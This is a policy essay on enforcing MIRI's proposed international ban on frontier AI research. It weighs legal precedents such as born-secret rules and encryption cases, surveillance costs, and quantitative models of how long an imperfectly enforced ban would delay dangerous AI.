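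This argument is strong for large training runs but weaker for algorithms. Researchers in a friendly country could share an office, recruit openly and argue about each other's results, all of which would be hard for an underground group. They could also publish their methods, making them available to people inside the coalition. MIRI accepts that better algorithms might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a state with little compute many years.

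MIRI cites North Korea and Iran to show how the world can deal with countries that seek dangerous technology, but the results in both cases are mixed. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its arsenal despite years of severe sanctions. Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Attacking a host country that already had nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous. MIRI also sees a risk that countries with their own chips would doubt that sabotage could work, abandon the agreement and join the race.

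Much depends on how many countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they think the next country would probably need a couple of years. They expect that the two powers could bring in or contain nearly every other country, since most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with one or both. But containment would hardly work against the United States or China. If either sheltered the researchers, the researchers would have a huge supply of chips, and their host could veto action against them under the November draft.

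## What the law allows and what the policing would cost

A country that joined the agreement would still have to make the banned research a crime under its own law. Legislators would have to define the offence clearly enough for a court to apply it, and in some countries judges could strike the law down because it restricts speech. The police would also need powers strong enough to find violators, and those powers could themselves do harm.

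### Defining the offence

Suppose a chemist finds a faster way to train a model that predicts how proteins fold. The November agreement encourages research on applications like hers. But if her method also speeds up the training of language models, she has arguably done restricted research by accident. A prosecutor would have to prove that she knew about the second use, unless the law punished her whether she knew or not.

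Legislators could define the offence by its outcome, for example as building any AI that might cause human extinction, instead of listing forbidden methods. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that such a rule would take effect only after the harm, when nobody would be left to enforce it. This slightly overstates the problem, because a law can punish people for creating a risk. But the prosecutor would have to convince a court that a particular program could have killed everyone, and AI researchers themselves disagree about that.

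The post recommends banning precursors, meaning specific, measurable steps that come before the harm. Drink-driving laws work this way. A blood test is enough to prove that a driver was over the alcohol limit, so the prosecutor does not have to show that the driving was dangerous. The post takes its models from nuclear arms control, including thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In practice, these figures guide inspectors and export officials and do not limit what a country may own. For AI, the post suggests thresholds such as the ability to replicate without human help or to deceive people systematically, though only as illustrations.

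Those are abilities of finished models, and a research ban has to deal with people who test ideas on small ones. The nearest equivalent might be a rule against any method that cuts training compute by more than 10 percent. But nobody knows how much a method saves before testing it, and some methods save little in a small model and a lot in a large one. A researcher would have to finish the experiment to learn whether she had broken the law. A rule against comparing general-purpose training methods without a licence would be clearer, but it would cover ordinary coursework in machine learning.

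The post also calls for strict liability, which makes people responsible for a violation whatever they intended. It warns that companies would otherwise treat fines as a cost of doing business and look for gaps in the rules, as multinationals do with tax. Strict liability is reasonable for a company with lawyers to check its projects, but it fits badly with the 20-year sentences in the bill from Sanders and Casar. American courts usually presume that a serious crime requires a guilty state of mind. Export law, one of the post's own examples, allows civil fines without proof of intent but requires a wilful violation for a criminal conviction. Legislators could fine careless researchers and imprison only those who knew what they were doing, but to imprison anyone, prosecutors would have to prove what the researcher knew about her own experiment.

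### Secrets that nobody may publish

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and his phrase became the usual test.

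Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply that test to a law that would classify AI research as secret. They expect courts to treat such a law as a prior restraint and to uphold it only if the government has hard evidence of danger. In nuclear cases the government could point to what the bomb had already done, but Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even extinction.

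They also think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not a model's weights. People write, teach and debate algorithms, whereas weights are billions of numbers that only a machine can use. Academic work would have the strongest protection, and commercial research perhaps somewhat less. The government could therefore more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop a student from posting a ten-page paper, although the paper might do more to weaken the ban.

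MIRI's closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule covers even what a private person works out without seeing a government document. Scher and colleagues want their Research Controls division to do for AI what the National Nuclear Security Administration does for nuclear secrets, deciding day by day what the restrictions cover.

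Only one court has directly addressed whether the born-secret rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it, reasoning that a nuclear war could end the right to life and every other right. Six months later a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine then published the article. No higher court ruled on the question, so the decision does not bind other judges.

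Prosecutions under the Act are rare, partly because a public trial can reveal more of the secret. AI cases would have the same problem, because to prove that a method was dangerous, the prosecution might have to explain to a jury how well it worked.

In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) considered a born-secret rule for AI very unlikely without a national security crisis, and reported that many legal experts would think it unconstitutional. They added that when the original born-secret rule took effect, nearly all the relevant research had been done inside a secret government project. By contrast, private companies do most frontier AI research, and much of the earlier work is already public.

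A narrower law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the government forbid inventors from disclosing what is in their patent applications. Violators face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Fischer and colleagues report that only 21 orders against private inventors were in force in 2020, down from 48 the year before. Inventors can claim compensation but rarely get any, because they can't show that a secret invention would have made money. The law would hardly affect an underground researcher, who would not apply for a patent, and it does not cover someone who posts a discovery online before applying.

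### What happened with encryption

Encryption is a closer comparison than nuclear weapons, because the government was trying to control mathematics and code. For decades the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By then his supporters had printed the code as a book, which they could legally export, and people abroad scanned it back into computers.

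Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. The State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but did not extend the ruling to object code, the version a machine runs. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could hear the case. Before they did, the government lifted most of the restrictions, and Bernstein never got a final ruling.

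In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges may also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another upheld an order that barred a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. By then copies were all over the internet, and people had printed the code on T-shirts.

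Mark and Scher note that courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, but have disagreed about whether it counts as speech. A ban on working code for a new training method might survive on those grounds. A ban on explaining the method in English would be much harder to defend, and a competent programmer could turn the explanation back into code.

The encryption rules affected companies more than activists. American firms sold weaker encryption abroad for years to keep their export licences. The National Security Agency also persuaded some cryptographers to submit papers for voluntary review in the 1980s. It made few requests, and in a handful of cases it asked authors to withhold their results. But when the agency objected to a paper by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle in 1989, one programmer who disagreed, John Gilmore, made it public.

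### What no court has settled

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, or whether a predicted catastrophe can justify suppressing research. It is also unclear how far the Constitution protects unpublished experiments. Governments already restrict experiments that use dangerous germs or human subjects, so a ban on running certain training experiments would probably be easier to defend than a ban on describing them.

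*Why a research ban?* relies mainly on a law against publishing, which is a problem for MIRI because published papers, though easy for police to find, have the strongest claim to legal protection. Experiments at home have a weaker claim, but the police may never hear of them.

Congress would also have to pass a new law. Mark and Scher conclude that no federal agency can classify AI research under existing law. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and courts would almost certainly put AI in that category.

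Even with that permission, an agency might be too slow. A significant rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 180 days, and a second review of up to 90 days. If both reviews took the full time, each change would take between seven months and a year, plus drafting time. The emergency changes in the MIRI drafts would have to take effect at once. Congress could allow this by exempting the agency from the usual steps, and exceptions for military and foreign affairs might already apply. But American courts can throw out a criminal law that does not give people fair warning of what it forbids, and a change made overnight might not give that warning.

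### Europe and China

The European Union bans some uses of AI but not research into it. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits practices such as social scoring and indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build a facial recognition database. The LessWrong post notes that a company may still develop such a system internally, and that the penalty is mainly a fine once the system is on the market or in use. A research ban enforced the same way would do almost nothing to stop someone with no product and little money.

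European law allows stricter measures. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, but legislators may limit that right in ways that are necessary and proportionate. A European court would probably weigh the danger against the loss of freedom, without the strong presumption against prior restraints that American courts apply. National parliaments write most criminal law, and some have made certain research a crime. In Germany, a scientist who creates a human embryo for research can go to prison for up to three years.

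China's courts would be a much smaller obstacle. The country's constitution mentions freedom of speech and of scientific research, but courts cannot strike down a national law for violating it. The government already treats some scientific information as state secrets, and in 2020 it added certain AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. Other countries would have more trouble finding out whether China was enforcing the ban, because trials that involve state secrets are closed to the public.

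### Whether a lasting ban would need a police state

Some critics think the legal problems are minor compared with the political danger. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher at EleutherAI, wrote in 2023 that the global government needed to enforce a ban would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny", which she counts as an existential catastrophe. Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher who studied past innovations) wrote that an indefinite pause would probably either require "a worldwide police state" or fail in the long run.

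On this argument, a ban could lead to tyranny even if nobody wants it. As algorithms improve, dangerous AI takes less compute, until a personal computer is enough. Researchers can also move to whichever country has the weakest rules. To keep the ban working, authorities would then have to monitor homes in every country, and no government could stay outside the system. This would remove the usual check on an abusive state, which is that people can leave it.

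The supporters' view of the danger strengthens this objection. If a single violation could kill everyone, officials could justify almost any search, and they would find it hard to defend missing a few researchers in order to protect privacy. They could also cite a permanent emergency whenever someone proposed reducing their powers.

History gives some reason to doubt that a ban must lead to a police state. No American nuclear reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, because regulation and high costs led investors to put their money elsewhere. Opposition from scientists and activists has also stopped many experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, although most of them were legal. New technology tends to come from a few places with skilled people and plenty of money, and if a government breaks up one of these clusters, it does not automatically reappear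 in the nearest permissive country.

A police state might also be less durable than it looks. To last for centuries, an institution has to persuade each new generation to keep it going, and a ban that people believed in might outlive one that depended on fear. Barnett conceded that ordinary institutions might sustain a pause for about 50 years, but thought a thousand-year pause would require something more drastic. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, so the disagreement is partly about how long the ban has to hold.

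But these precedents are weaker evidence about research at home. A nuclear reactor is very hard to build in secret, and it can't be copied and shared like software. Many of the abandoned technologies also offered little profit, whereas cheaper AI would be valuable to almost any business.

### Watching data centres and watching people

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that regulating AI chips would not require a police state. He defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China. Chip factories, the companies that buy their chips, and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Alexander notes that American manufacturers and pharmacies must do the same for Xanax, an addictive medicine, yet a month's supply costs about $14 and most people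 never notice the rules. He guesses that Plan A would make the chip industry more tightly regulated than about 95 percent of American industries, up from about the middle.

This is a good reply to people who think inspecting data centres would lead to tyranny, but it does little to defend a research ban. Plan A would require AI companies to publish the research behind their models so that others could catch up, which is close to the opposite of what MIRI wants. Alexander also contrasts the Xanax rules with the ban on cocaine, which led police to raid homes without knocking and search people in the street. Banned research is more like cocaine than Xanax, because it can take place in any home and there would be no company to inspect. But it would involve far fewer people, so the police might need to search far fewer homes.

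Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse a system that centralises AI infrastructure, monitors training and tracks researchers, but they argue that continuing the race is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and it might never be possible to remove them. They also argue that governments already use many of the same powers, for example to inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports. To prevent abuse, they suggest keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control among several countries and making the system transparent.

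The comparison with the race persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is a century away would be accepting new police powers now to avoid a distant concentration of power. Some of the safeguards also conflict with one another. An agency can't be fully transparent about which algorithms it has banned without helping people find them.

Much of the argument about a police state comes from people imagining different kinds of monitoring.

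| Proposal or fear | What the authorities would watch | Who would be under watch |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres | Mostly large companies |
| MIRI's November agreement | The above, plus clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and researchers' employment | Companies and thousands of researchers |
| The ban that Belrose and Barnett fear | Personal computers everywhere | Nearly everyone |

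MIRI's agreement could move into the last row if home computers became powerful enough for dangerous work. Scher and colleagues want the research ban partly to prevent that, so in their view it protects privacy in the long run. Critics can reply that the ban protects privacy only if it works, and that a government that found people evading it would be under great pressure to start monitoring homes.

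The cost of monitoring people depends on how many could do the banned research. If one official can keep track of 20 researchers, checking their employment and interviewing each once a year, the 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies would require 250 officials, and the 70,000 people who attend top conferences would require 3,500. Many countries together could afford that. If ten million people had enough skill to be a danger, monitoring them the same way would require 500,000 officials.

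### The cost to people who obey

Even a modest programme would burden innocent people, because screening a large group for a rare crime produces mostly false alarms. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against university scientists. Police arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 on charges that he had concealed ties to China. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, and the department ended the initiative the following month after critics accused it of bias against people of Chinese descent. If enforcement of a research ban began with lists of AI experts, it would put many foreign-born scientists under suspicion again.

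Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. They also expect the agreement to mean losing some benefits of more capable AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead.

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as another risk. Inspectors in a data centre might see trade secrets or military work, and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their computers. The agreement therefore allows gentler checks at sensitive sites, though they worry that other countries might consider this unfair.

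The reporting system could also leak the banned research. The domestic agency that takes reports of accidental discoveries would share them with the Research Controls division, where every member country has a representative. An honest researcher's report could therefore give a dangerous method to officials from dozens of governments, some of which might have covert projects that could use it. The division could restrict who read each report, but its members would then have to trust one another's judgement about findings they had not seen.

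AI safety research might suffer the most from a broad ban, because it often uses the same methods as the work MIRI wants to stop. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. A regulator first seeing the method under a ban would have good reasons to both encourage and forbid it.

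The Research Controls division could classify such work as controlled instead of banned. But fewer people could then check the results, and independent researchers might not get permission. The training limits would also keep safety researchers from testing their ideas on newly trained large models, although they could still study existing ones.

Delays in safety research could lengthen the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after researchers have built a record of several years' success in making AI pursue the goals people intend. If a safety method also made training cheaper and the authorities kept it secret for that reason, most of the people who could test it would never see it.

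## How long an imperfectly enforced ban would hold

A ban that some people evaded could still delay the development of a dangerous AI system. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly the remaining researchers reduced the compute needed to build one, and on how much compute they could get. There is plenty of evidence on how fast algorithms have improved while the research was legal, but very little on how fast they would improve if most researchers stopped.

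### How fast algorithms have improved

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that showed how well language models predicted standard collections of text. In simplified form, their formula for a model's error is

error = *A*/(*N* × e^(*at*))^*α* + *B*/(*D* × e^(*bt*))^*β*

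where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, *t* is the time in years, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The two exponential terms treat better methods as if they made the model larger and gave it more data. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for a given error falls at a yearly rate of *a* + *b*. Ho and colleagues found that it halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three.

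This estimate leaves out post-training, and some later estimates that partly include it are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, rates models by their scores on many tests. Its main method gives a factor of about six a year, but relies on only 12 of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves ability. A cruder method compares older models with newer ones that match them using less compute. Its median was about ten, with results from 2 to 400, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

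Scher used much the same method on more models in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several levels of ability, he found every model that had reached it with less compute than any before and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of nearly 60 in an average weighted by his own judgement. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, while using about a tenth of the training compute.

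Readers objected that the method was too sensitive to single models. One of the lines implied that the compute needed fell 30,000-fold in a year. It began with Grok 3, which took a huge amount of compute, and a model that used far less reached the same level about a week later. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, the average dropped to 44 while the median stayed at 16. He expected a factor of 20 for the following year. The main critic turned down his offer of a bet but forecast about 13, so they disagreed less than they had seemed to.

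Other kinds of evidence give estimates closer to the older figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about three from the falling prices of open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets roughly 3.5 from the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this work and settles on about ten. The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four others and gives most weight to the cost of running a finished model.

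| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many tests | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, as a best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold, as a best guess | 2 to 200 |

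### Catching up and going further

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher's figure is for catch-up, which is how quickly people can reproduce an ability with less compute once somebody has shown that it is possible. Progress at the frontier is how much the best ability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute rises as algorithms improve. It is harder to measure because nobody in 2012 trained a model with the compute of 2023 to show what the old methods could do.

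Catching up with an existing model is probably easier than being first. The developer knows the goal is achievable, may have heard how others did it, and can use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation only reproduces existing abilities with less compute, so an underground group could use it to imitate today's open-weight models but not to create the first superintelligence.

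The 60-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how soon offenders might reach superintelligence. It better indicates how soon home computers might run models as capable as today's best. If today's best models were already dangerous when the ban began, the catch-up rate would be the rate to worry about.

Even the lower estimates may be too high for an underground network, because they come from years when companies kept training larger models. The most useful methods that Gundlach and colleagues tested save more in larger models, so the same methods looked better each year just because companies used more compute. Epoch AI calculates from the study's results a gain of about 2.2-fold a year for the largest models. A limit on training runs would stop this kind of progress even if nobody found the researchers.

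Better data may also account for much of the measured progress. Companies spend billions of dollars on that data, which a few hobbyists could not do. But Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, so a limit on compute would not stop all progress.

### A simple model

Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous system falls at a steady yearly rate of

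ln 3 × *s*^*λ*

where *s* is the share of the old research effort that survives the ban and *λ* (lambda) measures how strongly progress depends on effort. If *λ* is 1, a tenth of the effort produces a tenth of the progress. If *λ* is 0.5, it produces about a third, perhaps because many of the people who stopped had been doing the same work as others. The time until the required compute has fallen by a factor *F* is then

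*T* = ln *F* / (ln 3 × *s*^*λ*)

If the compute needed fell a hundredfold, a run at MIRI's prohibited limit of 10^24 FLOP would take only 10^22, a size anyone could run without reporting it. The table's last column replaces ln 3 with ln 10, for a field that had been improving tenfold a year.

| Effort that survives | 3-fold a year, *λ* = 0.5 | 3-fold a year, *λ* = 1 | 10-fold a year, *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
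| 100 percent | 4 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10 percent | 13 years | 42 years | 6 years |
| 1 percent | 42 years | 420 years | 20 years |
| 0.1 percent | 133 years | 4,200 years | 63 years |

These times are illustrations, and the longest ones only mean that the ban would fail for some other reason first. Scher's guess that 1 to 10 percent of effort would survive gives 13 to 42 years in the first column. At 1 percent, raising the starting rate from three to ten cuts the time by about half, while changing *λ* from 0.5 to 1 multiplies it by ten. So *λ* could matter much more for a ban than the starting rate, which researchers have argued about a lot.

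### How strongly progress depends on effort

Tadepalli's model of AI research includes a parameter, *λ*, which is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. No one has measured *λ* well, because past data can't separate it from other unknowns, including how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence that algorithmic progress sped up drastically between 2012 and 2023, although the field grew enormously. The extra researchers may have added little because they duplicated each other's work, in which case losing most of them would barely slow progress. Or further advances may have become harder so quickly that the field needed more people each year just to maintain its pace. A ban would then be much more effective than in the simple model, because offenders would face the harder problems with far fewer people.

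Tadepalli's figures allow a rough calculation of the second possibility. The pooled 2.5-fold yearly gain came while research staff at leading companies were growing about 2.4-fold a year. If effort instead dropped to a share *s* and stayed there, the paper's equations imply that the total gain after *t* years would be about

(1 + 0.86 × *λs*^*λ* × *t*)^(1.07/*λ*)

The 0.86 is the old growth rate of effort on a logarithmic scale, and the 1.07 is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. With a tenth of the effort and *λ* at 0.5, a hundredfold gain takes about 56 years, compared with 16 years in the simple model from the same starting rate. But the 95 percent interval for the 1.07 runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The gain would take more than a thousand years at the low end and 11 years at the high end.

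Secrecy might also make underground research less productive, because separate groups would repeat each other's work. But the few researchers who carried on might include some of the best.

### Sudden advances

The model's least realistic assumption is that progress follows a smooth curve. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That was nearly two years of progress for the whole field, and for a field with a tenth of the effort and *λ* at 0.5, it would be almost six years in a single paper. An advance of that size would shorten the 13 years in the table to less than eight, or to about two if it were at the top of the interval.

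Gundlach and colleagues describe the history of language models as long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. If a change as large as the transformer comes once every ten years at full effort, and becomes rarer in the same proportion as other progress slows, a tenth of the effort would produce one about every 32 years. The chance of at least one in the first 13 years would then be about one in three. A ban could therefore seem secure for a decade before a single discovery halved, within a week, the time it would continue to hold.

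The calculation would be irrelevant if an approach needed little compute from the start. Automated research could also increase the amount of research that continues under a ban, even if no more people broke it. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulated cases, AI systems that improve AI produce ever faster progress without additional chips or human researchers. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability.

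### Chips already in private hands

The model also leaves out how much compute offenders have. The next table assumes that a dangerous system would take 10^26 FLOP to train with the methods available when the ban began. This figure is illustrative, since nobody knows the real one. It is ten times the 10^25 FLOP that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. The table also assumes that each owner trains for a year at 40 percent of full speed, that a tenth of the pre-ban research effort survives, and that *λ* is 0.5.

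| Hidden hardware | Fall in compute needed first | Wait, from 3-fold a year | Wait, from 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good home computer | 24,000-fold | 29 years | 14 years |
| 16 H100s | 500-fold | 18 years | 9 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 8-fold | 6 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 H100s | None | None | None |

A government with 10,000 hidden chips would not need better algorithms, so a research ban would not delay it. Stopping it would depend on finding the chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of that size.

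Delay would also increase the amount of computing power that a ban misses. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate and the same share goes missing, a ban that began a year later would leave about 2.5 times as much computing power unaccounted for.

The first row matters most to MIRI's case for banning research. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that if powerful AI could be trained on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures against it would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. Police would then have no special equipment to look for, and this is the stage at which the ban's critics expect governments to monitor home computers.

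Better chips would shorten the time a ban could hold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the computing power a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If that trend continued under a ban, a dangerous system would become cheaper to build even without better algorithms. With 0.1 percent of the research effort and *λ* at 0.5, a hundredfold fall in cost would take about 10 years, compared with 133 years if only algorithms improved. A research ban would therefore achieve little without the restrictions on better chips that both MIRI drafts include. Those restrictions would have to cover chips in home computers.

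### What MIRI wants the time for

MIRI accepts that the ban would eventually fail. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it argues that with enough time, researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI, or a rogue actor would get around the rules. MIRI guesses that a permanent ban would require draconian control over people's thoughts and activities. It also does not want a permanent ban, because it hopes that humanity's descendants will explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

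MIRI plans to use the time a ban provides to make people smarter. It thinks today's scientists depend too much on trial and error for a problem they must solve on the first attempt. It hopes that several decades of biotechnology, perhaps including genetic engineering, could produce researchers able to do so.

This plan needs a long ban. If the technique worked only on embryos and took five years to develop, the first people to benefit would be 25 in the ban's thirtieth year. They would still be in primary school if the ban ended after 13 years, and would have about a decade to work if it lasted 42. China, which would share control of the November agreement, has also made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. If someone found a treatment for adults, people could benefit much sooner.

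Research during the ban might also shorten it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that people who study existing language models will learn enough to build much more efficient AI long before they learn enough to make it safe. A government that encouraged such studies to improve safety would also be helping people build more efficient AI.

### Whether a ban favours the unscrupulous

An imperfectly enforced ban would change who does AI research. The people who obeyed it would tend to be those who took the law or the danger seriously. After twenty years, the only people with recent experience might be those who cared about neither. If a secret project then succeeded, there would be no comparable AI to oppose it.

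Scher and colleagues accept part of this. They write that if only cautious actors stop, others "will continue the march toward superintelligence", so they propose a global ban that the United States and China would enforce together. They also argue that the present race does not reward caution. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because he believes others would build superintelligence without him, and other worried developers are in the same position.

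A lead would also matter less if progress were slow. In the simple model, offenders with a tenth of the old effort take 13 years to do what the legal field would have done in four. This is a fair reply when the offenders are scattered researchers with a few chips each, but it is much less convincing when the offender is a government with thousands of chips, a paid staff and no need to hide from its own police.

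The two sides also disagree about whether it matters who builds a superintelligence. MIRI believes one built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, however careful the builder. If so, only the timing matters, so any delay is worthwhile.

If care makes building superintelligence safer, the value of a ban depends on how likely the ban is to fail. Suppose a careful company would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superintelligence now, and a 5 percent chance if it waited for better safety research, while a covert project would have a 50 percent chance. The ban would then reduce the risk only if the chance of a covert project succeeding first was below about 11 percent. If the careful company's risk today were 30 percent instead, the ban would reduce the risk as long as the chance of a covert project succeeding first was below about 56 percent.
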